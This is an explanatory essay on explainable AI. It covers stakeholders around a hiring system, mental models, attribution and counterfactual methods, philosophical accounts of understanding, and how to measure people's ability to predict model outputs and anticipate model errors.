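# Understanding AI systems: how much people need, and how to measure it

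## Who needs to understand an AI system, and for what purpose

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sort job applications, flag tumours on X-ray images, advise judges and answer questions in ordinary language. Some people use the outputs, some are affected by the resulting decisions, and others build, inspect or regulate the systems. People often say that all of these groups need to understand the systems, but it is less clear what that understanding consists of and how much each person needs, and in particular whether a person must be able to predict where a system will go wrong.

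Most current AI systems rest on machine learning, in which developers fit a mathematical model to a large set of examples instead of writing out rules, and then apply the model to new cases. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a category, usually with a probability, such as a 90% chance that an image shows a tumour. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very large neural network that developers train first to predict the next fragment of text in a vast body of writing, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. Because a language model can produce almost any text, while a classifier has a short list of possible outputs, asking someone to predict a language model's output is a much less precise demand. Large models of either kind contain so many learned numbers that nobody can find the reason for an output by reading them, which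 is why they are commonly called "black boxes". Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that an AI system may combine several models and usually adds business rules and guard rails that turn predictions into actions.

People wanted machines to explain their outputs long before current AI systems existed. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had an explanation component. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, by Preece, Harborne and colleagues, says that the builders of such expert systems wanted explanations in order to test the systems and to win users' trust. The systems could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion, but developers often found these traces hard to interpret, and end users found them largely unintelligible. Neural networks do not provide even this kind of trace. The research field that tries to fill the gap is called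 explainable AI, or XAI.

### The people around a hiring system

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, give the example of a company that uses an AI system to support its hiring. The system ranks applicants using application data, such as résumés and cognitive ability test results. A hiring manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. April, an applicant ranked tenth, is rejected. Sam, an external auditor, checks whether the system meets a particular standard of fairness, and a developer can alter the system if it does not.

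Each of these people is a stakeholder, meaning anyone with an interest in the system. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) sort stakeholders into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators, and collect what each class wants from more than 100 publications. Auditors should be listed separately, as Preece and his co-authors had done earlier under the name "system examiners".

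| Stakeholder | In the hiring example | Goal | A typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The hiring manager | Good decisions | Should I follow this ranking? |
| Affected person | April | Fair treatment and a way to contest the decision | Did my gender count against me? |
| Developer | The engineer who maintains the system | Repair and improvement | What do I change to remove this fault? |
| Auditor | Sam | A sound check against a standard | Do the outputs meet the standard, and will they go on meeting it? |
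| Deployer | The company's management | A responsible decision on whether to use the system | Is it lawful, and will our staff accept it? |
| Regulator | A public authority | Workable rules and clear accountability | Who answers for a mistake? |

Other authors divide people into more classes. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, add accident investigators, courts and insurers, and *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) includes advocacy groups. One person can also belong to several classes. These lists come mostly from what researchers have written about stakeholders, and much less from asking the stakeholders. Where a publication did not say who held a goal, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a class themselves, using what they call mostly common sense.

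The main difficulty for users is knowing when to rely on the system. Overreliance means following the system's output when it is wrong, as when a manager passes over a strong candidate because the system ranked her low. The opposite error is distrusting a system that works, which loses its benefits. Deployers fear this error most, because they waste money on a system if their staff refuse to use it.

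These goals can conflict. An explanation that helps one person can harm another, so no single amount of understanding suits everyone involved with a system. April would like to know exactly which entries in her application moved her down the list. If every applicant knew that, some would tailor their applications to the system, and the company would lose a useful test. Martens and colleagues observe that a lender that tells a rejected applicant "with an income above $3,000 you would have got the loan" also reveals its threshold to competitors. Langer and colleagues cite earlier work on automated personnel selection in which extra information made a system seem more transparent to participants but less acceptable.

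### What there is to understand

"Understanding the system" can refer to at least four different things.

April wants to understand one output, her own rejection. Researchers call an explanation of a single output a local explanation. The reason the system placed her tenth is a fact about the system, and it can be confused with whether she would do the job well. Martens and colleagues note that even data scientists with experience in causal analysis confuse "why did the system deny me credit" with "why am I not credit-worthy".

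A global explanation, which tries to convey how the system works in general, is more useful to the hiring manager. Speith and colleagues argue that if the company is to hold the manager accountable for judging applicants with the system's help, the manager may need to know how the system generally uses information about applicants.

Users also need to know which kinds of input the system gets wrong and what to do when that happens. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists the questions that lead people to look for an explanation, and it lists "How do I avoid the failure modes?" separately from "How does it work?" The distinction matters because a manager might know that test scores weigh heavily in the ranking but not know that the software garbles résumés with an unusual layout.

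Finally, people may need to understand the organisation around the system, because its members chose the training data and decided which errors to tolerate. The makers of a driverless car, for instance, may accept that it often mistakes other objects for pedestrians if that means it misses fewer real ones. McDermid and colleagues stress that a technical explanation can show that a feature carried great weight but cannot justify giving it that weight. For that, one has to go back to the people who trained the model. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the United States defence research agency DARPA, likewise want decision makers to understand how the AI works, the mistakes it can make and the safety measures surrounding it.

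### Mental models

People who deal with a system form what psychologists call a mental model, an internal picture of how it works that they use to explain and predict what it does. The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people carry small-scale models of reality in their heads and try out actions on them before acting. Forty years later, Philip Johnson-Laird built a theory of human reasoning on it. Martens and colleagues quote his statement that "understanding consists in having a working model of the phenomenon in your mind."

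Donald Norman observed in 1983 that people form mental models of a device by using it, and keep adjusting those models until they get workable results. The models are usually not technically accurate. They are incomplete, people forget parts of them, and people have only a weak ability to "run" them, or predict in their heads what the device would do next. The models still have to be functional, and they often are.

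Norman's observations leave open how good a mental model needs to be. Suppose the hiring manager's model is "high test scores move applicants up the list". It explains many rankings and predicts a fair number of new ones, but it doesn't help with the garbled résumé. Whether the model is good enough depends on what the manager is trying to do. That purpose also matters when measuring understanding. Langer and colleagues write that a mental model can be studied by comparing it with the actual system to find gaps, or by testing what it enables the person to do. Speith and colleagues take the second approach and treat understanding as six abilities, from recognising what an output means to designing such a system.

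### Explanation methods

An explanation method is a technique that produces information about why a model gave an output. Some models, such as small decision trees, hardly need one, because anyone who can read the diagram can follow the short series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an output. For larger models, researchers usually apply a separate method after training. Martens and colleagues remark with some irony that this deals with one complicated piece of software by adding another.

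Attribution methods, the most popular family, mark the parts of an input that most influenced the output. LIME, a widely used one, would make many slightly altered copies of April's application, run each through the system and record the outputs. It would then fit a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to these results and present the weights as the importance of each feature. This relies on the assumption that a simple model can imitate the complicated one for applications very similar to April's, which may not be true.

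A second approach comes from cooperative game theory. It treats the features as players and the prediction as their joint winnings, which it divides among them by a rule that allows only one division. The resulting shares are called Shapley values. Calculating them exactly requires considering every combination of features, and an application with 20 features has over a million combinations, so practical tools such as SHAP approximate them. For images, many methods instead calculate how strongly a tiny change in each pixel affects the output, then colour the picture accordingly to produce a saliency map.

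A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. For example, the system would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $200 more.

McDermid and colleagues give an example of what attribution can contribute. They trained two neural networks on the records of 1,839 hospital admissions to predict whether an intensive-care patient would be ready to come off a mechanical ventilator within the next hour. The networks were similarly accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. An attribution method then showed that the first gave almost no weight to age, gender and ethnicity, while the second gave noticeable weight to age and gender. This comparison helps a regulator ask the developers a better question, but McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, because blinding a model to such characteristics rarely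 removes the risk of bias and can increase it.

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) distinguishes understanding an AI system from having methods to explain it. It uses "explainability" only for the degree to which a human can understand the reasons behind a system's decisions, regardless of which methods are available.

### From explanation to goal

Most of the field assumes that an explanation affects a person's understanding, which in turn affects outcomes such as performance. In Hoffman and colleagues' version, good and satisfying explanations give the user a good mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and good performance. Langer and colleagues widen the last step from performance to any goal a stakeholder may have. In their version, a method supplies information, the person gains understanding by working through it, and that understanding affects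 whether the goal is met.

They also distinguish two goals. April may want to know whether the system is fair, and she may want it to be fair. Understanding the system is almost enough to meet the first goal. But understanding changes the system only if somebody acts on it, and April cannot rewrite the software. Sam's job is to find out whether the system is fair, so that knowledge is most of what he wants.

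Each of these steps can fail. The information may be false. Martens and colleagues describe a credit explanation based on "employment stability", which the model doesn't use, and SHAP results in which the important features differ between two runs of the approximation on the same case. People may also fail to understand sound information. Technical detail that helps an expert developer can confuse a novice, and time pressure reduces how much anyone takes in.

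People can also feel that they understand an AI system when they do not. Martens and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge who sees that a prediction about reoffending was based mainly on the defendant's unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record. The judge rejects a plea agreement because of these features, without realizing that the model had predicted a low risk.

The step from understanding to the goal is the least certain. A person who learns when a system fails may come to trust it less, which improves their judgement but is bad for a deployer who wanted them to accept the system. People also reach goals without understanding. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Berry and Broadbent in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited and even incorrect. Good results therefore do not prove that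 someone has a good mental model, and a person who controls a system well under familiar conditions may be unable to do so when conditions change.

Authors differ in how firmly they state this last link. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) asserts that better mental models lead to higher performance when people work with AI. Hoffman and colleagues introduce the whole chain as "by hypothesis" and add that the tie between performance and mental models is "not to be taken for granted". The more cautious wording fits what Langer and colleagues found in their review. Most of the publications claimed that explanations serve some goal without testing the claim, and several that did test it reported mixed or inconclusive results. Hoffman and colleagues propose checking the link directly by comparing the mental models of the participants who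 perform best and worst with a system against an expert's.

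## Philosophical accounts of what understanding is

Computer scientists tend to define an explanation by the understanding it produces. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions. In three of them, an explanation is information that makes something understandable to people or adds to their understanding of it. The fourth uses "interpretable" instead, which Leue and colleagues define using the phrase "understandable terms". Under definitions like these, we need to know what understanding is before we can tell whether an explanation has worked. Philosophers have long argued about this, mostly with science in mind, and several have recently applied their answers to AI.

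### Grasping how things hang together

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes a person who knows why the planet is warming because they have heard many times that greenhouse gases are the cause. Páez concludes that this person does not understand why it is warming, because they cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after an eruption the size of Krakatoa's. April, the rejected applicant, could be in the same position. If the company tells her that her test score was too low, she knows why the system ranked her tenth, but she may not know whether five more points would have changed anything.

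Philosophers usually say that such a person lacks a grasp of how the facts fit together. Linda Zagzebski speaks of "grasping relations of parts to other parts", and Stephen Grimm of a system whose parts depend on one another. But "grasp" is a metaphor, and Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, treats it as a placeholder for whatever relation between a mind and the explanatory facts produces understanding. He proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. If he is right, an explanation that mentions "employment stability" gives little understanding to a hiring manager who cannot tell which résumés the system would count as stable.

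Other philosophers fill the placeholder with a longer list of abilities, and Speith and colleagues collect several of these lists. Alison Hills lists the abilities to follow an explanation, to put it in one's own words and to draw conclusions about relevantly similar cases. Grimm adds the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Henk de Regt holds that people who understand a phenomenon scientifically can make predictions about it, build models of it and use a model to control it. Elgin's *Models in Scientific Understanding* describes understanding a topic as holding a connected network of commitments that rests on fact, responds to evidence and allows non-trivial inference and perhaps action. Her *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) defines grasping something as being able to manipulate it to serve one's ends, an idea she takes from Hills.

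The lists only partly overlap. De Regt explicitly requires prediction, while the closest item in Hills's list is drawing conclusions about similar cases, which would cover applications much like April's and perhaps no others. So philosophers disagree about how much a person must be able to predict about something to count as understanding it, even when AI isn't involved.

Some philosophers doubt that understanding needs its own theory. Kareem Khalifa argued in 2012 that philosophers can say everything they want to about scientific understanding in terms of explanations and how people come to know them. This dispute has limited bearing on measurement, because even if understanding is a kind of explanatory knowledge, a researcher still has to find out whether a person has it, probably by setting a task.

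### Simplifications that are "true enough"

Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, argues that a person can understand a system even if their picture of it is false. Science depends on models and idealisations that nobody believes are literally true, and she calls the useful ones "felicitous falsehoods".

Her main example is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas (R is a constant). The law leaves out the attraction between molecules. A later equation by van der Waals includes it, and the virial equation,

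pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …,

becomes as accurate as one likes if one keeps adding terms (N is the number of molecules, and k another constant). Physicists still use the short law. At low pressure the extra terms change very little, and the success of a formula without them shows that attraction makes no difference there worth mentioning. A student who met only the long equation would have to work out which terms to ignore. Too much information, Elgin argues, gets in the way of understanding.

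According to a passage that Páez quotes from her, a simplification can be "true enough" if it is approximately true, if it departs from the truth in irrelevant respects, or if it fails only in cases that people do not care about. Whether it is true enough depends on what it is used for. Economists studying overall car sales can treat buyers as rational because individual quirks cancel out, but a psychologist who wants to know why teenage boys like flashy cars cannot.

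The hiring manager's rule of thumb about high test scores fails for the garbled résumé. If she considers such résumés too rare to matter, the rule is still true enough for her, but she will miss the system's mistakes on them. People concerned about failures therefore need to be careful about which cases they treat as unimportant.

Not every philosopher accepts that understanding can rest on falsehoods. Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, grants that Elgin has drawn attention to neglected features of science but argues that defenders of a truth-centred view have several plausible replies. Others take the middle position that only the central claims must be true. For AI systems, these views differ less than they seem to, since Elgin also requires understanding to be grounded in fact. On all of them, a manager who thinks the system judges applicants' photographs, when it has never received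 any, has misunderstood it.

### Six abilities

Speith and colleagues adapt this work into an account for AI systems. They look for a conception of understanding that is useful in explainable AI, not a definition of it, and they set four criteria.

The conception should draw on all the disciplines involved, because a lawyer who demands understanding and an engineer who promises it need to mean the same thing. It should be flexible enough to distinguish what April needs from what a developer needs. Researchers should be able to test it through observable behaviour. It should also explain how understanding contributes to goals such as fairness.

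They argue that abilities meet all four criteria. Their evidence for the first is that many fields already describe understanding in terms of abilities. A standard scheme in education runs from remembering to creating, research on pilots and other operators distinguishes perceiving a situation from projecting how it will develop, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks causal reasoning in three levels, from association through intervention to counterfactuals. The fields do agree, but somewhat loosely, because they choose different abilities. They may also have all settled on abilities partly because they needed something to test.

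From this survey they derive six groups of understanding-related abilities.

| Ability | What the person can do | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Tell what a piece of information stands for | The manager sees that the output gives April tenth place |
| Assessing | Judge whether an output, or some other aspect of the system, is inadequate or too likely to be | April judges whether her gender wrongly counted against her |
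| Predicting | Say roughly what the system will do with an input | A careers consultant expects the system to rank April well and tells her to apply |
| Intervening | Change the input or the system to get a chosen result | April adds details that she knows carry weight; a developer alters the system to make it fairer |
| Explaining | Say what caused an output, or how the parts of the system work together | The manager tells April which entries led to her rejection |
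| Designing | Specify the parts of a system and their organisation so that it meets set requirements | A developer constructs features and rules that give fair and accurate rankings |

Recognising is enough for a manager to follow the system's recommendations, but it is harder than it sounds. Many lay people cannot read a saliency map or a correlation matrix, particularly one without proper labels, so such explanations are no use to them.

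Some outputs are easier to assess than others. Anyone can see that an image classifier is wrong when it labels a person as an animal, even if they know nothing about the classifier. Recognising a wrong output after seeing it is called error detection. It is much harder to judge from the output alone whether a rejection was fair, and April may need to know which information led to the rejection.

Explanations can be partial or complete. If the hiring system is a decision tree, someone who points to education as an important influence has partly explained a ranking. A complete explanation would describe every branching point, how the points are arranged and how they produce the output together. Such a description would amount to a design for the system. Speith and colleagues do not count training a neural network as designing it, because the developer never specifies how the network works.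 By that standard, the engineers who train a large language model cannot design it.

Experimenters had tested most of these abilities before anyone categorized them. Piltaver and colleagues gave participants decision trees and asked them to check parts of the tree, work out its output for a given input, and find which values to change to get a different classification. These tasks require assessing, predicting and intervening. In the experiments that introduced LIME, participants had to choose between classifiers that were equally accurate but relied on different strategies, find out why one was failing, and improve it. Speith and colleagues know of no experiment on designing, which is usually too hard to use as a task.

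Failure anticipation combines predicting with assessing, so it is not the same as any of the six. To say in advance that the system will wrongly reject a certain kind of applicant, a person has to expect the rejection and judge that it would be wrong.

### Why the order is only a tendency

Speith and colleagues draw the abilities as a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom and designing at the top. Intervening and explaining share a level. A person can know how to change a system without being able to explain how, or describe it well without having the technical skill to change it.

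They present the order as a tendency, because the difficulty of an ability also depends on what the person applies it to. It may be easy to assess whether one ranking used an applicant's gender and very hard to assess whether the system is fair across thousands of applicants. People can also have a higher ability without a lower one. An engineer who knows nothing about personnel work may be able to explain exactly how the system produced a ranking but unable to say whether the ranking was appropriate. So a researcher who finds that someone can explain a system still has to test the abilities further down the pyramid.

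Each ability also comes in degrees. One consultant may predict an applicant's ranking to within a place or two, while another can predict only whether the applicant will land in the top half. Other things being equal, the first consultant understands the system better.

*Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) gives a formal account of degrees of understanding. The standard for counting as understanding something can change with the setting, even when what a person grasps stays the same. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may count as understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun. The same answer would not be enough in a university seminar, and a student who does well there may fall short among astrophysicists.

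Wei builds on a logical analysis of the step from knowing why to understanding why. Write φ for the fact in question, t : φ for "t explains φ", and K for "the person knows that". Knowing why φ then has the form

∃t K(t : φ),

which means that there is some explanation t, and the person knows that t explains φ. Understanding why has the form

∃t₁ ∃t₂ K(t₂ : (t₁ : φ)).

Here the person also has a second explanation, t₂, of why the first one explains the fact. April knows why the system ranked her tenth if she knows that her low test score explains it. To understand why, she would also need to know why a low score leads to a low rank. The reason might be that the system gives the test extra weight when an applicant has little experience.

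Wei extends this to a series of increasingly strict levels and adds a way to write "this person understands why φ better than that person". The comparison always concerns a particular fact, so a developer may understand better than the manager why the software garbles a résumé, but understand less well why the company wants test scores to count so heavily. The logic doesn't specify what makes one level stricter than another, so anyone using it has to determine that from the situation.

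### Predicting without knowing the causes

Predicting means reasoning from conditions to their likely result, while intervening means reasoning from a desired result back to the change that would produce it. Speith and colleagues argue that the two therefore require different knowledge. People can learn to predict a system by observing its inputs and outputs, without knowing how it turns one into the other. To intervene, they usually need to know which inputs or components affect the result.

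Suppose the consultant has noticed over the years that the system ranks graduates of a certain university highly, and she uses this pattern to make good predictions. The system actually ignores the university and rewards high test scores, which these graduates happen to have. Her predictions are good because the university and the scores went together among the people she had seen. But if April takes a short course there and adds the university to her résumé, her rank will stay the same because the course doesn't change her test scores.

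The line is not sharp. In practice, people often need some insight into how a system works before they can predict it accurately, and someone may find a successful change by trial and error. Páez is sceptical about how far trial and error can go. He argues that a person who adjusts inputs and watches the outputs is generalising from a few cases, whereas genuine counterfactual reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works. He also points to dataset shift, where new cases differ from the data developers used to build the model, so past patterns no longer hold. People who know only the old patterns cannot tell which of them will fail.

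### Objections to the account

Maya Krishnan objects that abilities are more plausibly a consequence of interpretability than what interpretability consists in, and one can say the same about understanding. Daniel Wilkenfeld makes the related point that circumstances can stop people from showing what they understand. Someone who can no longer speak may understand a system well but be unable to explain it.

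Speith and colleagues accept that abilities may not capture the whole concept of understanding, but reply that their account only has to be good enough to use, and that with AI systems the circumstances often matter too. If Sam, the auditor, understands why the system is unfair but cannot get this across to the company, the system will stay unfair. This reply seems right for deciding what Sam's job requires, but it is less convincing for measurement, because a badly worded questionnaire could make a person who understands look like one who doesn't. Krishnan would go further and pursue goals such as fairness directly, without relying on a theory of understanding.

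The opposite worry is that people can appear to have an ability without understanding anything. A manager can repeat an explanation she read on the screen. People can also guess the system's decisions. If it rejects nine applicants in ten, someone who always answers "rejected" will be right about 90% of the time without reading any applications.

Speith and colleagues answer that these people never had the abilities, because repeating does not count as explaining, nor lucky guessing as predicting. That reply alone doesn't solve the problem, since someone still has to tell a guess from a prediction. Their more useful, practical advice is to ask people to reformulate an explanation, or to make predictions for a range of changed inputs. For example, if a test uses pairs of applications that differ in one entry and receive opposite decisions, someone who always answers "rejected" gets one of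 each pair right, so their score falls from 90% to 50%.

The same reasoning excludes self-reports, because people systematically overestimate how well they understand things. Excluding them matters most when the parties have conflicting interests. For example, a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to give April an explanation that makes her feel she understands her rejection when she doesn't.

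A philosopher with a demanding view of understanding could accept all these precautions and still say that a passed test is only a fallible sign, as Speith and colleagues concede. Doctors also work with fallible signs, and they need to know how often a sign misleads. In the 1984 study, a researcher who tested only how well people controlled the simulated industrial process would have overestimated their abilities. Reporting each ability separately, in this case that people were good at intervening and poor at explaining, avoids that mistake and the need to decide whether they "really" understood.

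### Whether an opaque model can give understanding

Some philosophers doubt that people can understand opaque models such as large neural networks at all, though the discussion so far has assumed that they can. The debate involves two questions that are easy to confuse: whether people can understand the model itself, and whether they can use a model they don't understand to learn about the world.

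Páez addresses how people can understand a model. Philosophers of science traditionally require an explanation to be true, and he thinks nobody can meet this requirement for the decisions of a black-box model, even in principle. That is probably too strong, because anyone with access to a trained network can inspect every number in it and repeat its calculations. People still lack a true account short enough to follow. His conclusion therefore still holds, because people who can't follow a complete and true account need something simpler. He recommends simplified models of the model, such as a small decision tree that behaves roughly as the network does.

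Páez compares simplified models to an underground railway map. The map distorts distances and the course of the tunnels, but it has to show the right lines, stations and connections. Similarly, a good simplified model has to fit the original closely enough, its limits have to be stated openly, and its user has to be able to understand it. That last condition also covers how much time the user has, which he says researchers had entirely neglected. Doctors and parole officers do not need a computer scientist's knowledge, but Páez thinks they need some picture of how the model works, at least around the case in front of them. He does not think it is enough to know which inputs go with which decisions, which he compares to trusting an oracle.

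Will Fleisher defends explanation methods such as LIME on similar grounds. Critics often object that these methods replace the system with a simpler one and then explain the replacement, but Fleisher answers that scientists do this all the time. He regards the explanation as an idealised model of the AI model, which can misrepresent the AI model and still help people understand it. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) likewise concludes that an explanatory model can never correspond perfectly to the original.

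The weighted sum that LIME fits around April's application matches the model closely near it and less well further away, as a straight line does when laid against a curve. If Fleisher is right, people should ask how far from April's application the sum can safely be used, rather than object that it is a simplification. Physicists know that the ideal gas law works at low pressure, but users of explanation methods seldom know where their approximations work. Páez quotes a 2019 complaint by Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter that the field generally avoids testing its approximations or establishing where they hold. So a stakeholder can do without any detail that makes no difference to their question, but they need to know where the simplification stops working.

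In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan discusses learning about the world through an opaque model. She starts with a famous simulation by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two kinds of counter stand on a board and a counter moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After several rounds, the board is segregated. The simulation shows how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences, and people can learn this from it without knowing whether Schelling used a computer or coins. Researchers could find out whether real neighbourhoods became segregated in this way only by studying real neighbourhoods. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

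Sullivan applies this to Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the records of about 700,000 patients and tested on 76,214 of them for 78 medical conditions. It predicted some conditions that doctors find difficult to predict, including schizophrenia. One of its makers said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan argues that knowing the network's exact weights would not help a doctor understand why certain entries in a record are associated with schizophrenia. The doctor lacks evidence that the network's patterns correspond to causes of the disease. In her view, the doctor needs to know, at a high level, what the model relies on and how well science supports the connection, but does not need the fine detail. If the model were a complete black box, the doctor could not have even this high-level knowledge.

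Critics reply that Schelling chose his own rule and could state it in a sentence, whereas a network learns rules that nobody chose. They add that checking whether a model's features matter in the world requires knowing which features it uses. This makes it harder to separate the model from its link to the world, although Sullivan already concedes part of the point by requiring high-level knowledge. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) also questions the comparison with simple models like Schelling's. In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that when a mistake would do more harm, people need stronger outside evidence for the model and more transparency about how it works.

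Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish a real process f, a model h that approximates f, and an explanation g that approximates h. Scientists check whether h is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens in the world, and whether g is faithful by comparing it with h. Neither check involves looking at how f works inside, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model may not show how f works. Oh and Jin borrow Fleisher's description of g as a model of a model, one step further from the world than h.

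Suppose the hiring system predicts job performance very well, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies on how far applicants live from the office. Sam and April have learned something they wanted to know about the system, but the management still doesn't know whether long commutes make people work worse. Distance might just be correlated with something else that affects performance. To find out, the company would need evidence from outside the system, such as a comparison of how staff perform before and after they move house.

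### From the concept to a test

Conceptual analysis can settle what to measure. A claim that someone understands a hiring system is too vague to test until it specifies what they understand (one ranking, the system in general, or the labour market), which ability they have, and how well they must perform. The analysis also rules out some evidence in advance, such as a participant's report that an explanation was clear, or a score they could have got by giving the same answer every time.

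Philosophical accounts of understanding cannot establish whether people have these abilities. Experiments are needed to find out whether attribution charts help hiring managers predict rankings, and whether managers who predict well also notice mistakes. For example, to learn whether a manager who has studied fifty rankings can predict the next one, a researcher has to ask her for a prediction before she sees it. Speith and colleagues leave it to further research to determine which experimental tasks best capture each ability.

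## A formal account of the difference between predicting outputs and predicting errors

A manager who can predict every ranking may still not know which rankings are mistakes. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal account of why, using three functions.

### Three functions and 32 studies

Let X be an input, such as a loan application. Then

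- f(X) is the true answer, for instance whether the applicant would repay the loan;
- g(X) is the model's answer;
- z(X) is the error indicator, which is 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X) and 0 if they are the same.

A person's understanding consists of their own approximations of these functions, written fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ. Researchers measure each approximation by asking the person for answers and counting how many match the function's outputs. Different stakeholders need to understand different functions. A loan officer mainly wants to understand f, because the bank wants to lend to people who will repay. A rejected applicant cares more about g and especially z, since an error is a reason to appeal.

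Chen and colleagues used the functions to sort 32 studies in which researchers gave people explanations of a machine-learning model and then measured their understanding quantitatively. Output prediction, counterfactual simulation and questions about which features most affect the model's output all test a person's grasp of g. Studies of whether people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong test z, and studies that score people's final decisions test f. Chen and colleagues knew of no quantitative test of behaviour that fell outside this scheme, though they left out self-reports.

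The tests of f and z can coincide. If there are only two possible answers and the person can see the model's answer, judging it wrong is the same as choosing the other one. But a person can do perfectly on tests of g while knowing nothing about z.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose a bank's model predicts whether each of 100 applicants will repay a loan, and it is wrong about 10 of them. Ana has studied the model for months and can predict all 100 outputs, but she assumes they are right, so she expects no errors. Ben cannot predict the outputs, but he knows the model is weak on self-employed applicants. He flags all 12 of them, and this group contains eight of the model's 10 errors.

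| Person | Outputs predicted | Errors caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 90 | Right about whether the model errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | All 100 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Ben | Cannot reproduce them | 8 | 4 | 94% |
| Someone who always says "never wrong" | None needed | 0 | 0 | 90% |

Ana knows g perfectly but does not know f. If she also knew who would repay, she could compare the two and find all 10 errors in advance. Predicting outputs is therefore enough to anticipate failures only if the person also knows the right answers. Ben knows neither function well, but he has learned something about z directly and can use it to improve decisions. If he waits for the outputs and reverses the 12 for the self-employed, he gets eight of those right instead of four, and the total number correct rises from 90 to 94.

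### Scoring predictions of rare errors

Ben's 94% looks only slightly better than the 90% anyone can get by saying "never wrong". Percentages like these are misleading when errors are rare. Suppose a third colleague, Carla, flags 20 applicants, catching the same eight errors and raising 12 false alarms. She is right about 86 applicants, so she scores worse than someone who knows nothing about the model and says "never wrong".

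Weather forecasters met this problem in 1884, as Ebert and Milne (2022) recount in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*. Sergeant John Finley of the US Army had made 2,803 tornado predictions, and over 96% were correct. Critics pointed out that he would have scored 98.2% by always predicting "no tornado". But Finley had some skill, since he correctly predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, about 15 times as many as would be expected from the same number of random warnings.

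The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a better score in the same year. It is the hit rate (the share of events the forecaster predicted) minus the false-alarm rate (the share of non-events the forecaster predicted as events). Ben's score is 8/10 − 4/90, or about 0.76, and Carla's is about 0.67. Ana scores 0, as would someone who flagged every applicant. Ebert and Milne argue that this is the only adequate skill score in the literature for rare and severe events.

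To interpret the score, we still need the base rate, which is how often errors occur. If the model made only 10 errors in 1,000 cases and Ben kept the same two rates, he would catch eight errors and raise 44 false alarms, so about 85% of his flags would be wrong. The score also gives the two rates equal weight, but a bank that thinks a wrongful rejection is much worse than an unnecessary review would want Ben to flag more people.

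A nervous reviewer may flag more cases than a relaxed one without knowing the model any better. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore propose analysing human overseers with signal detection theory. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person tells errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error. The two reviewers may be equally sensitive and differ only in response bias.

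In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied this theory to more than 41,000 human decisions from 10 datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where the AI was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. They were reluctant to take advice and not very good at telling good advice from bad.

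### What an explanation of the model leaves out

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about what Ana can learn from an explanation made from the model alone, such as an attribution chart. The explanation can help her predict an output she has not yet seen. Once she can see the output, the explanation cannot improve her understanding of the true answer or of the model's errors unless she brings some knowledge of the task.

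In the argument for the second theorem, an explanation method such as LIME computes an explanation E from the input X and the model g, without using f. Once X and g are fixed, E is the same whether or not the applicant goes on to repay, so it carries no information about the truth beyond what X and g already carry. Chen and colleagues also assume that g(X) is the best answer the model can give for X, and Ana has already seen that answer. Without knowledge of lending, the best she can do is follow the model.

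Their example is an alien who has to sort articles by topic but knows no human language. When an attribution method highlights the word "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category, which is a fact about g, but the alien cannot tell whether the association is correct.

A person who knows the task can use the same explanation to judge whether the model relies on relevant information and whether it uses that information sensibly. If a chart shows that the bank's model relies heavily on payslips, a loan officer will expect mistakes on applications from self-employed people, because the officer already knows that they don't have payslips.

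A person without task knowledge therefore cannot use such explanations to make the team of person and model more accurate than either would be alone. When people already know the right answers, as in identifying the object in a photograph, they don't need an explanation of the model's output to detect its errors. The explanation may still help a developer work out which other photographs the model will get wrong.

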